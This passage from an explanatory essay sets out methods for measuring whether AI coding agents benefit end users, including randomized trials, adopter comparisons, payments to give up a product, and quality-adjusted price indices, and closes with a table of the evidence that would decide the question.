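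Users who leave can also distort the result. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users complete a task. If 100 of those who failed give up on the product, the success rate rises to 89% (800 ÷ 900), though nobody is better off. Researchers should keep counting everyone who used the product at the start. They should also choose the tasks before the trial, so that a team can't pick the ones its new features improve. A trial that ended after three months would miss problems that tangled code causes later, and might measure teams while they were still learning to use the AI tools.

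### Comparing companies by when they adopted

A cheaper method is to compare companies that have adopted agents with companies that haven't yet, as Chen and Stratton did, but to track users' crashes, requests for help and completed tasks. The comparison group is essential because other things also change over time. In one two-week Microsoft experiment, a new design performed about 2% better than the old one whenever both ran in the same week. Comparing the new design in the second week with the old design in the first would have shown an 11% improvement, most of it due to other differences between the weeks.

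Even with a comparison group, the result can be wrong. If a company buys agents in the same month that it hires a new head of engineering, any benefit to users may come from the new manager. Each measure can mislead too. Requests for help fall if the company hides its contact form, and crashes per user fall if people open the app less often. The number of completed tasks is harder to distort, but a program can record a task as complete when the user has given up and accepted a wrong result.

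Some studies already do part of this. Chen and Stratton followed bug reports at hundreds of firms, more than the 562 products the trial above would need in total. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company that told its developers to double their output. The gains appeared ten months after the order, and developers who used AI eventually merged about 1.5 times as many pull requests. The pull requests were larger and contained proportionally more features and bug fixes, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pull requests. Reviewers couldn't keep up, and automated tools took over much of the reviewing.

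The number of changes that developers later reversed or had to fix stayed flat. That is encouraging, but it includes only faults that somebody noticed. When Microsoft's Office Online site changed its yes-or-no ratings to five stars, it lost more than 80% of its responses, and the company took eight months to detect, analyse and replace the new version. Kohavi and colleagues think there is almost no chance that anyone would discover a 3% drop and start a project to remove the feature that caused it. Extra changes could therefore slowly make a product worse without increasing the number of reversals.

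### Asking what users would accept to give a product up

Counts of crashes and completed tasks don't show how much users care about them. Economists can estimate this by offering people money to stop using a product. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers have used such offers to value search engines, Facebook and other free digital services, which add little to ordinary economic statistics because users don't pay for them.

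Researchers could offer each salon owner a random amount, from £1 to £50, to give up the booking program for a month. If half of the owners offered £15 accept, the program is worth about £15 a month more than its price to the typical owner, because an owner who gives it up also stops paying for it. Researchers should carry out at least some of the offers, so that owners have a reason to answer truthfully.

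For AI-assisted software, the more useful offer would be to pay users to go back to last year's version for a month. The amount they demand would measure how much they value the year's changes, including the ones they dislike. A company could make this offer to a random sample of users every year and compare the amounts from before and after its developers adopted agents.

Several things could distort the answers:

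- People often demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it.
- Someone may demand a large sum to give up an app they wish they used less.
- A person with two equally good calendar apps would give up either one for almost nothing but might want £100 to lose both, so adding up separate answers can give the wrong total.
- An old version may lack recent security fixes, and people may dislike switching back even if nothing has improved.

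The offers also go only to users, so they leave out the burdens on maintainers and strangers. A survey alone can't show that AI caused a change in value, so researchers would have to combine it with a trial or a comparison of adopters.

### Prices for the same quality

If faster coding makes software cheaper to produce, competition should pass some of the saving on to buyers, as lower prices or as better products for the same price. This gain may not show up in average prices. Suppose a basic booking program for salons costs £20 a month in 2025 and a version with reminders costs £26. In 2026 only the version with reminders is sold, for £23. The average price is £23 in both years, but salons that want reminders now pay about 12% less.

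Statisticians separate the two effects with a quality-adjusted price index. They collect prices and features for many products over several years and fit an equation such as:

ln(price) = year effect + b₁ × (has reminders) + b₂ × (takes payments) + …

The change in the year effect is the change in price for a product with the same features. If a price index built from these changes fell faster for the kinds of software where AI coding had spread most, that would suggest buyers were gaining.

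The example also shows how the index can mislead. A salon that never wanted reminders now pays £3 more for a feature it doesn't use, yet the index falls. Adding more and more features to the equation leads back to counting output. Most lists of features leave out reliability, so a program that is cheaper because its maker stopped testing it would appear to be better value. Prices may also fall temporarily because investors are paying for growth. The method doesn't work for free apps, open-source packages or tools that people make for themselves, which account for much of the new software.

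### Results that would decide between the two positions

No published study traces a productivity gain from developers to users. Chen and Stratton's comparison comes closest for faults, and Demirer and colleagues' app-store data come closest for use, but neither measures how much users benefit. The answers could differ between a polished product with millions of users and a program for an office that previously had no such software, so researchers should report the two separately.

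| Evidence | Result if users benefit | Result if AI mostly adds low-quality output | Closest so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial that gives AI tools to random teams | After a year, more of the original users complete their tasks | No gain in a trial large enough to detect a small one, or more failures | METR's trials, which timed developers and did not follow users |
| Experiments on single changes, before and after agents | More winners, with gains as large as before | More changes but no more winners | Spotify and Optimizely, without a clear comparison |
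| Companies that adopt at different times | Fewer crashes and more completed tasks per user | More faults, with completed tasks flat or falling | Chen and Stratton on bug reports; *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* on reversed changes |
| Use of new apps | Total use rises, and people keep new apps as long as older ones | Total use stays flat for years, and people delete new apps sooner | Demirer and colleagues, for the first three months after release |
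| Offers to give up a product or its latest version | Users demand more each year to go back to the previous version | Users would go back for little or nothing | Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers on free digital services, not on AI-assisted software |
| Quality-adjusted prices | Prices for equally reliable software fall faster where AI coding spreads | Prices fall no faster, or only because reliability falls too | None for AI-assisted software |
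| Costs to others | Users' gains exceed the extra work and losses of other people | Extra work and losses exceed users' gains | Stenberg's records of security reports at curl |
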